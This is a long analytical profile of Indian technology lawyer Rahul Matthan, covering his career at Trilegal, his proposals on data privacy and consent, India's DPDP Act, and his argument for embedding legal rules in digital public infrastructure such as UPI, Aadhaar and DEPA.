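# Rahul Matthan: Indian technology lawyer and writer on data governance and AI policy

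## From law school to a technology practice, a policy fellowship and a newspaper column

Rahul Matthan is an Indian technology lawyer who writes about how governments should regulate data and artificial intelligence. He co-founded Trilegal, one of India's largest law firms, heads its technology practice from Bengaluru, and has written a weekly column for the business newspaper Mint since 2016. His two books for general readers are *Privacy 3.0* (2018) and *The Third Way* (2023). People who follow Indian technology policy read him largely because he has helped the government draft a privacy bill, has sat on official committees on data and on AI, and advises companies affected by the resulting policies.

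Most of that public work concerns two systems and one statute. Aadhaar, India's national digital identity system, gives each resident a unique number linked to biometric data. UPI, the Unified Payments Interface, is the shared system through which banks and apps make instant payments. Both are standard examples of digital public infrastructure (DPI), the shared and open systems on which public bodies and private firms build services. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, or DPDP Act, is the country's first comprehensive data protection law. Parliament passed it after three earlier drafts had gone out for public comment (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). The detailed rules did not come until November 2025, and CIO Insider India (2025) reported that some key protections, including the duty to obtain informed consent, would not take effect for another twelve to eighteen months.

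### Law school and Dua Associates

Matthan turned to law after failing to get into any of the Ivy League universities in the United States or the engineering and medical colleges in India to which he had applied. In *Rahul Matthan Seeks the Protocol*, an episode of the podcast The Seen and the Unseen recorded in December 2023, he told host Amit Varma that a lawyer was "absolutely the last thing I wanted to be". A student one year above him at school had joined the first intake of the new National Law School in Bengaluru and came back to recommend it. Matthan sat the entrance exam and joined the second intake.

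The school was an experiment, the first of India's five-year law colleges. By Matthan's account, students at an ordinary law college of the time paid a clerk to mark them present, crammed from old exam papers and learned the trade by working in a lawyer's chambers. The National Law School expected its students to attend classes. It began in three borrowed classrooms under an asbestos roof, but it could attract leading practitioners as visiting teachers. Ram Jethmalani, one of the country's best-known criminal advocates, came for a week or two at a time to teach the law of murder. When the regular professor recited a judgment, Jethmalani would get up and explain what he had argued in that case, and why. Matthan says he went through the motions as a student, partly because nobody had yet gone from such a degree to a career and he had no idea what the wider reading was for.

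He graduated in 1994. That year the faculty ran the school's first formal campus recruitment, and Dua Associates, an established Delhi firm, hired three of the graduates for its Bengaluru office. A retired general counsel of the consumer goods company Hindustan Lever ran the office, which had almost no other staff, so the three graduates did everything else, from office administration to meeting clients. In a larger office, they would have dealt with clients only through a partner for years.

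Being in Bengaluru mattered as much as the empty office. Akshay Jaitly, later one of Matthan's co-founders, writes in his history of their firm (Jaitly, 2025, *Trilegal*) that even at the turn of the millennium the city was "a bit of a legal services backwater". But its software industry was about to take off, and companies were preparing for the Y2K problem because they feared that computers storing years as two digits would fail in 2000. A young lawyer with direct access to such clients got technology questions even if he hadn't sought them.

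Matthan could follow the technical half of those questions because he had been playing with the office computer. His only training was a school holiday course in the programming language BASIC. The machine had a 2,400-baud modem, which his colleagues used when the fax broke down, and he worked out how to use it to dial into a local bulletin board, a forerunner of the internet that ran on one man's computer. It had a single telephone line, so only one person could connect at a time, and polite users downloaded their messages, hung up, wrote their replies offline and dialled in again to send them. None of this had anything to do with his job, and he told The Seen and the Unseen that it mainly rid him of any fear of technology. He kept experimenting. When the paper that introduced Bitcoin appeared, he worked through it before there were any popular explanations, and he bought a single coin early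 on to learn how buying one worked. He says he does this because clients will one day ask him what the law says about a new technology, and he cannot tell them if he does not understand it.

### The founding of Trilegal

Two years into the job, he concluded that Dua Associates would never give him the partnership it had held out to him. He left and set up on his own four years after graduating, which fits with his dating his work as a technology lawyer from 1998. He co-founded Trilegal in 2000. Legally India's *Trilegal* lists six founders: Matthan and Prem Ayappa in Bengaluru, Akshay Jaitly and Anand Prasad in Delhi, and Karan Singh and Sridhar Gorthi in Mumbai. According to the same account, the three offices worked separately for a year before merging into one firm.

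Trilegal's founders were about thirty, and some of them hardly knew each other, but they all disliked family firms. Families owned many of India's leading practices, and still own several, a pattern Jaitly traces to a long tradition of sons following their fathers into the profession. The founders had worked in firms where inheritance got in the way of merit, so they ruled it out for their own children, though Matthan was not yet married. They also decided not to name the firm after themselves. At his old firm, Matthan had sometimes received an assignment two weeks after the client expected the answer, with a day to finish it, so Trilegal's lawyers were required to tell clients when work would be ready and to deliver it on time.

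These are the founders' own recollections, and they may judge their past decisions too generously. Matthan partly acknowledges this. He told Varma that they owed much of their success to arrogance and luck, that nobody who signed the partnership deed imagined the firm as it is today, and that they could have got richer faster without their principles.

### What a technology lawyer does

Matthan practises technology, media and telecommunications (TMT) law, very little of which happens in court. Jaitly estimates that over 95 per cent of India's qualified lawyers are litigators, while about three quarters of the work at a firm like Trilegal is transactional, such as acquisitions, joint ventures, financings and commercial contracts. He describes transactional lawyers as risk managers who look for what could go wrong in a deal and write protections into the contract. In TMT, much of the risk is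 regulatory, because the business is often newer than the rules that govern it.

An older biography, ATREE's *Mr. Rahul Matthan*, describes his earlier practice. He advised telecom operators and internet providers on regulation and on the business problems of rolling out a network, and he worked on outsourcing, e-commerce, biotechnology and new ways to deliver content to mobile phones. Trilegal now also lists digital finance, cryptocurrencies and platform technologies. Other biographies mention spectrum, encryption and the rules on maps. Legal 500, a directory that ranks law firms, singles out his work on employee data and on privacy impact assessments, in which a company examines how a product or process will affect people's personal data. The rest of his team handles matters such as data breaches and cross-border data transfers.

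Trilegal and the London firm Linklaters advised Vodafone on its $11.1 billion purchase of a 67 per cent stake in the Indian mobile operator Hutchison Essar, though Legally India does not name the partners who did the work.

Matthan thinks a litigator can answer a question with yes or no, but a lawyer advising a company that wants to enter India has to do more. If the company's plan is illegal, the lawyer needs to tell it what it could lawfully do instead, which requires understanding how the business makes its money. After about ten years of practice, he noticed that foreign clients who found Indian telecom rules absurd calmed down when he explained how a rule had begun, how a later government had changed it, and how a new technology had then arrived, leaving the rule in its current form. Explaining regulations through their history became his usual method with clients, and he used it in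 both books.

### Lockstep, committees and growth

Under Trilegal's lockstep system, a partner's share of the profit depends on their place on a common ladder, not on the fees they bring in. Legally India describes an early version in which each partner held between 10 and 40 points. If the firm made a profit of one million rupees and the partners held 100 points in total, each point would be worth 10,000 rupees. A partner on the lowest rung would receive 100,000 rupees and one at the top 400,000. The firm has since reorganised the ladder into levels and made every partner a part-owner, so these figures illustrate the method rather than current incomes.

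Matthan explained in The Ken's *Trilegal's Rahul Matthan on the firm, the partnership, and the principles* (2025) that lockstep is meant to keep the firm from depending on "rainmakers", the few partners who bring in most of the business. A partner who loses nothing by passing a client to a colleague has less reason to hoard the client. The weakness is that a partner whose clients bring in far more than his or her share could earn more elsewhere. Partners also still face individual pressure under lockstep, as Matthan told Varma that each has a revenue target and a team with which to meet it.

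The firm has grown large under this model, whatever its drawbacks. It began with six founders and two associates, and its revenue in 2001 was just under 2 crore rupees (a crore is ten million). Revenue reached 400 crore in 2020 and was approaching 1,600 crore in 2025, according to figures from Jaitly's book in Bar & Bench's *Trilegal co-founder Akshay Jaitly discloses how firm's annual revenues quadrupled from 2020-2025* (2025). Jaitly counted about 1,200 lawyers in 2025, 145 of them partners. By mid-2026 Trilegal's *About the Firm* listed 161 partners and more than 1,300 "professionals", which may include people who are not lawyers. A growing economy helped every large Indian firm in these years, but Jaitly cites a survey in which the six largest grew their headcount by 83 per cent on average over five years, while Trilegal's trebled.

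For most of its history the firm was run by committees and had no managing partner. The committees chose their members by consensus and voted only when consensus failed. Matthan served for many years on the Management Committee and now sits on the Board. He credits part of the firm's recent growth to a planned handover from the founders to a new leadership team. The handover was not complete in June 2026, when Gorthi was still on the Management Committee. By then the firm had also appointed its first chief executive.

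### Lawyer, adviser, fellow

Matthan speaks on policy in several roles, which are easy to confuse because the subject is always the same. He is a partner at Trilegal, where his clients include what Legal 500 calls "global tech giants". As a government adviser, he has helped to prepare privacy legislation, served on committees and advised the Ministry of Finance on digital public infrastructure during India's G20 presidency. He has also held fellowships at research bodies, and he writes a newspaper column that presents his own views.

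The fellowship at the Takshashila Institution, a public policy school and think tank in Bengaluru, is the older one. Takshashila's *Rahul Matthan* describes him as a Fellow in its Technology & Policy Research Programme but gives no dates. The description is several years old, since it lists him on Trilegal's Management Committee, which he has left, and on the Reserve Bank of India's household finance committee, which reported in 2017. It also mentions his weekly column, which began in 2016, so he was a fellow by 2016 or 2017. He may no longer be one, as his more recent biographies at Trilegal and the Future of Privacy Forum both omit Takshashila.

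In August 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank on data protection, still listed him as Senior Fellow, Global, in its staff profile *Rahul Matthan*. The Forum does not give a starting date for the appointment.

Readers may fairly ask how far Matthan's client work influences his policy work. In ETLegalWorld's *Trilegal partners discuss how institutions depth, AI and cross-border agility are reshaping*, Gorthi and another partner, Nishant Parikh, described the firm's policymaking as "an extension of client work, rather than something separate from it", because it helps the firm to foresee how regulators will react. The firm is thus open about the commercial value of its public service. Still, the best-known proposal Matthan published through Takshashila would make companies answer for harm done with personal data even when the user had clicked "I agree". Few technology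 companies would want such a rule, which suggests that he is not merely a spokesman for his clients. His closeness to the state matters as much. Takshashila credits him with helping to prepare the law on Aadhaar as well as the privacy bill, so when he defends Aadhaar's design, he is defending something whose legal basis he worked on.

### The column

The Mint column is called "Ex Machina". Matthan first proposed "Lex Machina", using the Latin word for law, to R. Sukumar, then an editor at Mint. Sukumar misheard this as the title of the 2014 film about an android that seems to become conscious, and said how much he liked it. Matthan admitted that he had wanted that name all along but had not expected a newspaper to accept it. He used it again for a Vaaka Media podcast on India's public technology, which ran for five episodes between January and May 2020.

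Each column runs to about 950 words, and the hard part is finding a subject every week. Matthan reads for two hours or more most mornings and keeps his notes in Roam, a program in which any note can link to any other. After some years, opening one note brings up others that he had forgotten and would never have connected, and a column often starts from such a pair. He told The Seen and the Unseen that the result is more often a different way of looking at a known fact than a new fact. If he worries that a piece will offend, he shows it to one or two people he trusts, who may tell him to soften a sentence.

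Matthan relies heavily on history in his columns, as he does with his clients. One column went back to the 1890s, when city dwellers feared that horse dung would bury their streets and farmers had begun to refuse it as manure. Cars then replaced the horses, and in time brought a climate problem that nobody had been worrying about. Matthan argued that people tend to fear the wrong consequence of a technology. "Forging the Narrative", a column from May 2025, starts with the art forger's need to invent a whole past for a fake object, then turns to modern technology that can produce such backstories on an industrial scale. These historical parallels make the columns readable, but evidence that people have panicked before doesn't show that they are wrong to worry this time.

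Matthan also publishes the columns online, with links to his sources, in an archive called *Ex Machina*. It is hosted on Paragraph, a newsletter platform where readers can "collect" a post as a token on a blockchain, and he chose the format to learn how such tokens work. He said in 2023 that no reader had collected a post, and by mid-2025 the counter stood at 14. The archive then had more than 2,600 subscribers and 111 posts, perhaps a quarter of what a weekly column would have produced since 2016.

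## Privacy law and the limits of consent

### A flight to Delhi and a draft bill

Matthan's policy work began with a conversation on a flight from Bengaluru to Delhi, soon after the government announced Aadhaar. He was sitting beside an acquaintance, Nandan Nilekani, the software entrepreneur in charge of the project, and asked him about privacy. Matthan did not object to Aadhaar's aim, which was to get rations and welfare money to the people entitled to them. But India had no general privacy law, its constitution did not mention privacy, and he thought nobody had worked out what would happen if the project went wrong. Nilekani agreed and pressed the government to act. Johri writes in *Aadhaar's Orwellian threat*, a 2018 review of Matthan's first book, that Nilekani also recommended Matthan to the prime minister, Manmohan Singh. Matthan plays down his part, and told The Seen and the Unseen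 that in a film of the story he would be "one of those extras who holds a cup of tea".

The Department of Personnel and Training was responsible for preparing a privacy law. The Government of India formed a group of officers in June 2010 to settle the main ideas, and the department held a workshop that August. Most participants were officials, with only two or three people from civil society, according to the Commonwealth Human Rights Initiative's *Government of India initiates discussion on privacy law* (2010). In October the department published *Approach Paper for a Legislation on Privacy*, which Matthan had prepared. He argued that Indians had been fairly safe because each government department kept its own files in its own format, so nobody could combine them. The Aadhaar number would link those files, and private firms might adopt it too. He rejected a proposal to let industries certify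 themselves, because a person whose data leaked would then have no legal remedy.

The approach paper had critics from the start. In *C.I.S Responds to Privacy Approach Paper*, written for the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, Hickok (2010) commended the drafters' use of international practice but saw a data protection law "masquerading as a privacy legislation". *Legislating for Privacy* (2014), published by The Hoot, criticised the choice of a corporate law firm with almost no experience of criminal procedure or constitutional law to write the approach paper. That was a serious gap, because the bill that followed also tried to regulate state surveillance.

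That bill, the Right to Privacy Bill of 2011, leaked several times but never reached Parliament. In December 2011 the government asked a small group under A. P. Shah, a former chief justice of the Delhi High Court, to prepare a paper to help with the drafting. The Government of India's *Constitution of Group of experts to deliberate on Privacy issues* (2011) lists among its members the director general of the Aadhaar authority, the president of the software industry's trade body and a television journalist. In May 2012 a minister told Parliament that drafting was at a preliminary stage, according to the Lok Sabha's *Right to Privacy Bill* (2012). The group's report that October set out nine principles. An organisation should tell people what it collects, obtain their consent, collect no more than it needs, use the data only for the stated purpose, let people see and correct it, limit its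 disclosure, keep it secure, be open about its practices, and be accountable for following the other eight principles.

Matthan worked these principles into the draft, but the government lost the 2014 election and the bill went no further. He says nothing from it survives in the present law. He admits that he "wasn't so enlightened" when he worked on it, because the draft depended on consent.

### The argument of "Beyond Consent"

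He changed his mind around 2016. The European Union had by then adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) but had not begun to enforce it, and India was about to start again on a law of its own. Matthan (2017), in *Beyond Consent*, a discussion paper for Takshashila, set out an alternative that he called the Rights Model and later described as an accountability framework. The argument runs as follows:

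1. Consent protects people only if they know what they are agreeing to.
2. Nobody can take in everything they would need to know.
3. Even a careful reader cannot foresee what companies will learn by combining data.
4. The company handling the data is better placed to notice harm and stop it.
5. The company should therefore answer for the harm, even if the person agreed.

There is good evidence that people do not read what they sign. Matthan cites a 2008 estimate that if Americans read every privacy policy they encountered, the lost time would cost the country more than $781 billion. When he asks conference audiences who has read the policies of all the apps on their phone, usually only one person raises a hand. Refusing the terms is also often unrealistic. Matthan told Founding Fuel in *Consent isn't enough to protect data. We need accountability* (2017) that a person who rejects WhatsApp's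 terms loses touch with friends who use nothing else.

Better forms might solve part of this. In Business Today's *Without Bias* (2019), the reviewer, a research director at the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, suggested giving each app a privacy score or replacing the long form with a short video. *Data Protection* describes a proposal for "data trusts" that would hold people's data for them and put privacy notices into plain language. These ideas address length and jargon, but not uses of data that nobody has thought of yet.

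Combined data is therefore the harder problem for consent. Someone may agree separately to share readings from a fitness tracker, a record of food purchases and the location of a phone. A company that combines the three can learn things that none of them reveals alone. Machine learning can even infer something intimate from data that is not personal, and Indian law did not require consent to collect such data. These problems do not mean the law must wait for harm and then assign liability. CGAP, an organisation that works on financial services for poor people, prefers to limit how companies use data. Under the rule proposed in its paper *India's Proposed Data Protection Bill Breaks from Notice and Consent*, companies could use data only in ways compatible with the service for which they collected it, and customers could not sign that protection away. Matthan distrusts limits tied to a stated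 purpose because companies state their purposes so broadly. CGAP's test partly avoids this objection because the company does not get to define what is compatible.

Matthan uses Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained data on millions of Facebook users, to show why companies are better placed than users to detect and stop misuse of data. Facebook had let people share information with friends of friends, a feature they liked because it helped them find people they had lost touch with. They could not have guessed that a consultancy would use it to collect data on people it had never dealt with. Facebook could see how outsiders were using the feature and could have cut off their access, while users learned of the misuse from the press.

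Matthan's case for holding companies liable is stronger when it depends on their control over an algorithm than on their ability to foresee what it will do. He writes in his own paper that even the most skilled data scientists cannot predict how a learning algorithm will process data. If that is true, a company may foresee no more than its customers. But he told Founding Fuel that he would hold a company responsible even for a biased result that nobody intended, because the company controls the process.

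### A refused loan under both models

Matthan's main example is a bank whose algorithm has learned from past data to refuse people from a disadvantaged caste, including an applicant with good credit. Such a lender could also look at phone bills and online purchases, as some small lenders were already doing in 2017.

Under notice and consent, the applicant can complain that the lender used her data without permission, but her complaint fails because she accepted the lender's terms.

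Under the accountability model, the lender could not use her permission as a defence. She could ask what data the lender holds, how it has used the data and who else has seen it. She could then complain to a Data Commissioner that the lender treated her unfairly. Certified auditors, whom Matthan calls "learned intermediaries", would check the lender's database searches for criteria that have no place in a loan decision, such as caste. They would also compare the algorithm's inputs with its outputs. If the results looked biased, the lender would have to let them examine the algorithm itself.

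If the applicant won, the lender would have to correct her record, repair the algorithm, notify others it might have harmed and compensate her for any loss it could not undo. If several companies shared the processing, she could recover the whole sum from any one of them, because Matthan wants each company to be careful about whom it passes data to. He caps damages at 5 per cent of worldwide turnover, which he gives as the European figure, but the GDPR's maximum fine is 4 per cent.

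Harm is hard to define. Matthan told Founding Fuel that anyone refused a loan "automatically" suffers financial harm, but a lender that correctly identifies a bad risk has not wronged the applicant. The law would need a test for bias, which Matthan leaves to the auditors' discretion, with the Commissioner checking them. His open questions include this problem and the risk that a bias may affect many people for years before anyone notices.

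### Objections and replies

In an interview with Founding Fuel, Matthan agreed that collecting data without prior consent goes against principles such as notice and purpose limitation. He thinks a notice is useless to someone who cannot tell from it what the danger is. He proposes instead that people control their data after it is collected, through a dashboard where they could order a company to stop using certain kinds of data. The dashboard would explain the consequences, such as losing navigation after switching off location. But people can switch off only what they know about, and Matthan concedes that they often will not know who has their data.

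His position on consent has also shifted. Under the proposal in the 2017 paper, companies would not need consent before collecting data, though they could keep asking for it because other countries required it. A year later he told India Business Law Journal, in *Trilegal partner pens book on privacy*, that consent should not be an integral part of privacy legislation. Yet in 2023, while summarising the same paper for The Seen and the Unseen, he said "you cannot collect my data without my consent". This later version fits more easily into existing laws because it keeps consent and adds liability, but it also keeps the long forms he had wanted to make unnecessary.

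The model depends heavily on a commissioner, a new profession of auditors and an advisory board to update security standards, none of which India had. "We will have to make it," Matthan told Founding Fuel. He compares the auditors to the chartered accountants who check company books every year, and hopes that firms will one day compete for AAA privacy ratings. Credit ratings are not an encouraging precedent, because issuers of debt pay the agencies that rate them, and before the 2008 financial crisis those agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities that later failed. Matthan does not say who would pay the data auditors.

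Matthan accepts that the cost of audits would fall hardest on small and medium firms. In the paper, he proposes making audits voluntary for start-ups unless their work could do serious damage. But he told Founding Fuel that small companies would have to bear the cost, because some of the worst leaks would probably come from them.

The state would have to follow the same rules as companies. Because the model does not require consent, Matthan sees no need for the usual national security exception. He would instead make broad searches subject to approval by a special court, like the one that approves intelligence surveillance in the United States. Varma, interviewing him for The Seen and the Unseen, worried that an oppressive government could use its power over companies' data to gather information on dissenters. Matthan replied by discussing the failings of consent and did not address that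 danger. He had admitted in the paper that he did not know what would happen if someone told the state to stop using data that it needed to identify them.

### *Privacy 3.0*

In *Privacy 3.0*, published a year after the paper, Matthan (2018) put the accountability model at the end of a much longer history. He said at the launch that he would not have written the book without Aadhaar. The book begins with the claim that privacy is not natural. Secrets are dangerous for animals in a herd, and they were for early human groups too. In the Kalahari, people built their huts so close together that they could hand utensils to a neighbour without getting up. When people took up farming, they built walls for security and only later used them for privacy. In Europe, by his account, a fireplace in the middle of the house needed a wall to support it, and that wall split the house in two. Once people could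 be alone, they could stop keeping up appearances and think, which Matthan regards as a source of art and science.

Later inventions made it easier to pry. When Benjamin Franklin ran the American post, he made his men swear not to open letters. Cameras needed a tripod and a sitter who kept still, until Kodak sold one that a stranger could carry down the street. The number of American newspapers grew from 100 in 1850 to 900 in 1890, and many sold gossip. That year two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, responded with an article in the *Harvard Law Review* that argued for a right to be left alone. Matthan thinks Warren's private motive was to shield his younger brother, who was gay, from public judgement.

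Matthan's account of constant observation raises a problem for his own proposal. The book describes the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. According to Matthan, inmates of such prisons suffered chronic stress and depression. If being watched does this much damage, collecting data can hurt people before anyone misuses it. But the harms he lists in "Beyond Consent" are financial loss, damage to reputation, manipulation of choice and discrimination. He does not claim the list is complete, but it is hard to see how anyone would prove a loss from simply being watched.

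In the chapters on India, Matthan explains why the constitution has no explicit right to privacy. B. R. Ambedkar, who led the drafting, favoured one. B. N. Rau, the assembly's constitutional adviser, thought it would hamper the police and prosecutors, as The Book Review recounts. Matthan believes that many of the framers trusted the police because they had been administrators themselves. His account corrects his 2010 approach paper, in which he wrote that the assembly never specifically discussed privacy.

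In *M. P. Sharma*, eight Supreme Court judges found no right to privacy in the constitution, which did not mention one. *Kharak Singh* concerned a man whom the police kept visiting at home after releasing him for lack of evidence. The majority again found no right to privacy, but Justice Subba Rao wrote a dissent that later judges drew on. Smaller benches then recognised the right but could not overrule the eight judges in *M. P. Sharma*. In August 2017, nine judges overruled that decision in *Puttaswamy* and placed privacy within the right to life and liberty. Matthan welcomes the judgment, but suspects that the judges might have reasoned differently if they had known that the framers had considered the right and rejected it.

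The title refers to three stages. In the first, people acquired private spaces. In the second, the press and the camera invaded those spaces, and lawmakers responded with privacy rights and rules about consent. In the third, the present, phones and databases record so much that people must work out again what privacy means. Matthan wants the law of this stage to hold companies responsible for harm without stopping them from using data. According to *Privacy #5* (2023), a reader's blog post on the book, he would give companies a chance to fix problems before penalising them.

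Reviewers liked the Indian history best. Johri found the constitutional debate fascinating, and Business Today's reviewer called the chapters on the failed bill "a terrific account of Indian realpolitik". But Johri thought Matthan raised fears about Aadhaar without saying enough about what might go wrong, and was surprised that he did not discuss the committee then drafting a new law. Several readers on Goodreads wanted more on the proposal, which comes only at the end of the book.

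The Business Today reviewer argued that if privacy is only a by-product of technology, it may not be a fundamental right, and that if it is fundamental, Matthan's history must be partly wrong. The reviewer cited the ancient Romans, who chatted in communal toilets but wore togas that kept them covered. This example weakens the claim that communal societies had no privacy. The rest of the objection is less convincing, because a right can be recent and still matter. Matthan calls privacy a privilege that more people should have.

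### What Parliament passed

A committee led by B. N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, produced a draft data protection bill in 2018. The bill replaced "data subject" with "data principal" and "data controller" with "data fiduciary". Matthan likes both changes. He thinks a "subject" sounds like someone under a ruler, while a fiduciary holds data in trust and can lose it by behaving badly. He had written of a company's "fiduciary responsibility" in 2017. But he told the podcast The Seen and the Unseen that Srikrishna did little beyond changing the terms, and he wished more of the fiduciary idea had reached the draft.

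More drafts followed, and Matthan continued to criticize consent. In 2021 he and three health researchers examined the limits of consent for India's planned electronic health records system, in an article republished by the Mittal Institute (2021). Parliament passed the DPDP Act in 2023, and the last duties take effect in May 2027 under its 2025 rules.

The Act still relies on consent. Sukriti and Srivastava (2026), in *Looking Beyond Individual Privacy*, trace this to sections 4 to 6, which cover lawful processing, notice and consent. The Act allows some uses of data without consent, such as paying state benefits or handling a medical emergency. It also contains parts of what Matthan wanted. A data fiduciary must obey the Act regardless of its contract with the user. The government can designate large or risky firms as "significant", and these firms must hire an independent data auditor,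 who somewhat resembles Matthan's learned intermediary.

The main difference is that the Act punishes companies for breaking its rules, whereas Matthan would make them pay for the harm they cause. Its fines are capped at 250 crore rupees, which for a global company is small compared with 5 per cent of turnover, and they go to the government. The government can also exempt its own agencies on grounds such as national security, while Matthan wanted the state to follow the same rules as everyone else. The applicant in his loan example could use the Act to see her data and correct mistakes in it. If the data were accurate and she had validly consented to its use, she could not use the Act to challenge the decision as unfair or to claim compensation.

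## The Third Way: putting legal rules into digital infrastructure

While India was still drafting the DPDP Act, Matthan was working on a different way to make companies respect privacy. A government could build a rule into software that companies have to use, instead of ordering them to follow it. Matthan outlined the idea in a March 2023 column, "Designing Data Governance". Juggernaut published the book-length version, *The Third Way*, late that year.

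### American, European and Indian rules

In the first of Matthan's three ways, the American one, companies write the rules. He traces it to section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Before that law, people could sue the owner of a web forum over a stranger's post, much as they can sue a newspaper over an article. Section 230 treated the owner more like a bookseller, who isn't liable for the contents of the books. Matthan doubts that the early internet, run largely by hobbyists, would have grown without this protection. But some platforms now have over a billion users, and their terms of service work like a constitution for those users.

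The second way is European. Legislatures write detailed statutes such as the GDPR, and companies must keep adjusting their products to comply.

The third way is India's approach, which puts legal rules into shared protocols, the technical instructions a program must follow to connect to a system. If a protocol has no command for searching a database of citizens, no app built on it can search that database, even if the app's owner wants it to.

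Anu Bradford's *Digital Empires*, which appeared at about the same time, also describes three models, but her third is China's state-driven system, alongside a market-driven American one and a rights-driven European one. In a column that shares his book's title, *The Third Way*, Matthan replied that the United States and China are more alike than either admits, because both leave the daily work of governing the internet to technology companies, though the Chinese state supervises its companies much more closely.

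The word "merely" understates the difference between the two countries, because an American company can take its government to court over an order to remove a post, which a Chinese company in practice cannot do. Including China in the first way also leaves out the comparison between China and India that a critic of India's system would probably make first, since both governments have strong control over the systems their citizens use every day. In an interview with Iyer (2023), *Data Breach Is A Fact Of Life In An Increasingly Digital World*, Matthan answered that Indian regulators set only a minimal framework and leave the services to others.

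The American law professor Lawrence Lessig argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software can restrict behaviour as effectively as law, and Matthan does not claim to have invented the theory. He likes the example of an error code that the web's designers reserved for pages requiring payment. Banks never built the system for tiny payments that would have made the code useful, and websites relied on advertising instead. Matthan argues that India has built the kind of infrastructure Lessig's theory calls for, partly without planning to.

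### How the infrastructure works

Matthan defines digital public infrastructure (DPI) by its design. It is open, so nobody needs a company's licence to connect. It is interoperable, so each part works with the others, and modular, so engineers can combine the parts like Lego bricks. It is also federated, so data stays with whoever collected it and moves only when someone needs it.

UPI has three layers. At the bottom, the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs a central switch that passes messages between banks. The banks in the middle hold the money, and the apps on top deal with customers. A payment is a pair of messages, an instruction to one bank to reduce a balance and an instruction to another to raise one by the same amount. Because everyone uses the same protocol, people with different banks and apps can pay each other.

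Companies can build their own products on top of the shared layer. The payments firm Paytm sold market traders a cheap speaker that announces each payment in their own language, so they can hand over goods without checking a phone. Other inventions became part of the shared layer itself. Each app once had its own QR code, and shopkeepers had to sign up for several, until a common standard, Bharat QR, replaced them.

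Matthan's main example of a value written into code is Aadhaar. Its designers chose to let an organisation submit a number and a name and receive only a yes or no, although letting officials search the database by number would have been quick to build. With the person's permission, a bank can also obtain a few basic details. Every service built on Aadhaar inherits these limits.

Matthan told Iyer that India did not invent fast payments, which more than 50 countries now have. He also said that no country yet applies his philosophy in its ideal form. He thinks India is unusual in how often it reuses the same building blocks.

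### A loan under DEPA

DEPA is the part of the infrastructure that Matthan considers most sophisticated. Suppose a shopkeeper applies for a loan and the lender wants to see her bank records. The old way was to collect printouts from the bank, have them notarised and hand them in. DEPA puts a company called a consent manager between the lender and the bank. In finance these companies are known as account aggregators, and they operate under Reserve Bank rules from 2016. Matthan and Ramann (2022), writing with the Carnegie Endowment, describe the transfer roughly like this:

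1. The shopkeeper signs up with an aggregator and lists the banks and insurers she uses. The aggregator links to them but cannot see into her accounts.
2. The lender sends the aggregator a "consent artefact", a machine-readable form stating which records it wants, why, and how long it will keep them.
3. The aggregator shows her the request, and she approves or refuses it.
4. If she approves, the aggregator sends a digitally signed request to her bank.
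5. The bank checks her approval, encrypts the records and sends them through the aggregator to the lender.

The aggregator carries the records but cannot read them, so it cannot build a file on her. The lender never approaches the bank directly. She can withdraw her consent later, and a log records what she agreed to. By August 2022 the system had fulfilled more than a million such requests.

But once the lender has opened the records, encryption cannot stop it from copying them, keeping them too long or using them to market insurance to her. Matthan and Ramann write that lenders "are not permitted" to keep data beyond the stated period, but this is an ordinary rule that somebody has to enforce.

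DEPA also depends on consent, which Matthan had spent years criticising. It fixes some of what he disliked, because the shopkeeper gets a short request about one transfer when she needs it. His other objections still apply. DEPA would work better alongside his accountability model than as a replacement for it.

The DPDP Act legally recognises consent managers. Matthan noted in 2025 that no other data protection law had anything like them.

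### The case for code

Matthan argues for the third way by pointing to the faults of the other two. Companies answer to shareholders and protect society's long-term interests only when these coincide with shareholders' interests. He does not blame them for this, but he does not want them writing all the rules. Statutes arrive late. The EU spent years negotiating the GDPR, and the technology had moved on by the time enforcement began in 2018. Heavy regulation also favours rich companies, which can afford to comply. A rule in a protocol, by contrast, binds every app as soon as it connects, and a regulator can change it without waiting for a new law.

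He gave Varma an example of that speed. Two apps, PhonePe and Google Pay, dominate UPI, and the NPCI could adjust the system so that no app handled more than a third of payments. He added that the NPCI had floated such a limit but not gone through with it. Changing the software was apparently easier than deciding to restrict two very popular apps, and writing rules into code does not speed up that decision.

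In *The Third Way*, a Law and Other Things podcast interview about the book, Matthan accepted that clear legal principles must come first, because engineers need them to know what to embed. His scheme would keep both statutes and company rules and add infrastructure as another tool.

India built its digital infrastructure before it had a general data protection law. The government issued the first Aadhaar numbers in 2010 and the Reserve Bank wrote its aggregator rules in 2016, but Parliament did not pass such a law until 2023. Until then, engineers and officials chose the values in these systems without one. Matthan and Ramann thought the delay might help, because India could learn from other countries' laws. But the method itself does not make the rules democratic. The decision not to make Aadhaar searchable was a good one, but Matthan acknowledged to Varma that a state with different values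 could design its protocols differently.

### The 47-year estimate

Matthan often supports his case with a figure from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. He told Law and Other Things that India achieved in nine years a level of financial inclusion that would otherwise have taken 47 years, "almost entirely" because of digital public infrastructure (DPI).

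The 47-year figure comes from *The design of digital financial infrastructure* (D'Silva, Filková and colleagues, 2019). The BIS published the paper with a notice that the views are the authors' own, and D'Silva and colleagues call the figure "one rough estimate". In 2011 data from 121 countries, they found that the share of adults with a bank account generally rose with income, from about 30 per cent at $5,000 per head to almost 80 per cent at $20,000. They then used growth forecasts from 2008 to work out when India would be rich enough to reach 80 per cent. They got 2055, 47 years after 2008, but India reached that level by 2017.

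This is a weak basis for "almost entirely". Comparing countries in a single year reveals little about how fast one country can change. The estimate also assumes that, without its digital systems, India would have expanded account ownership only as it got richer. In 2014 the government launched Jan Dhan, a campaign to open a bank account for every adult without one, and a paper-based campaign would presumably have opened some of those accounts too. Aadhaar clearly made the job cheaper. Matthan and Ramann cite a World Bank estimate that electronic identity checks cut a bank's cost of signing up a customer from $23 to $0.15. But we can't tell from the 47-year figure how much of the effect came from the technology and how much from the campaign.

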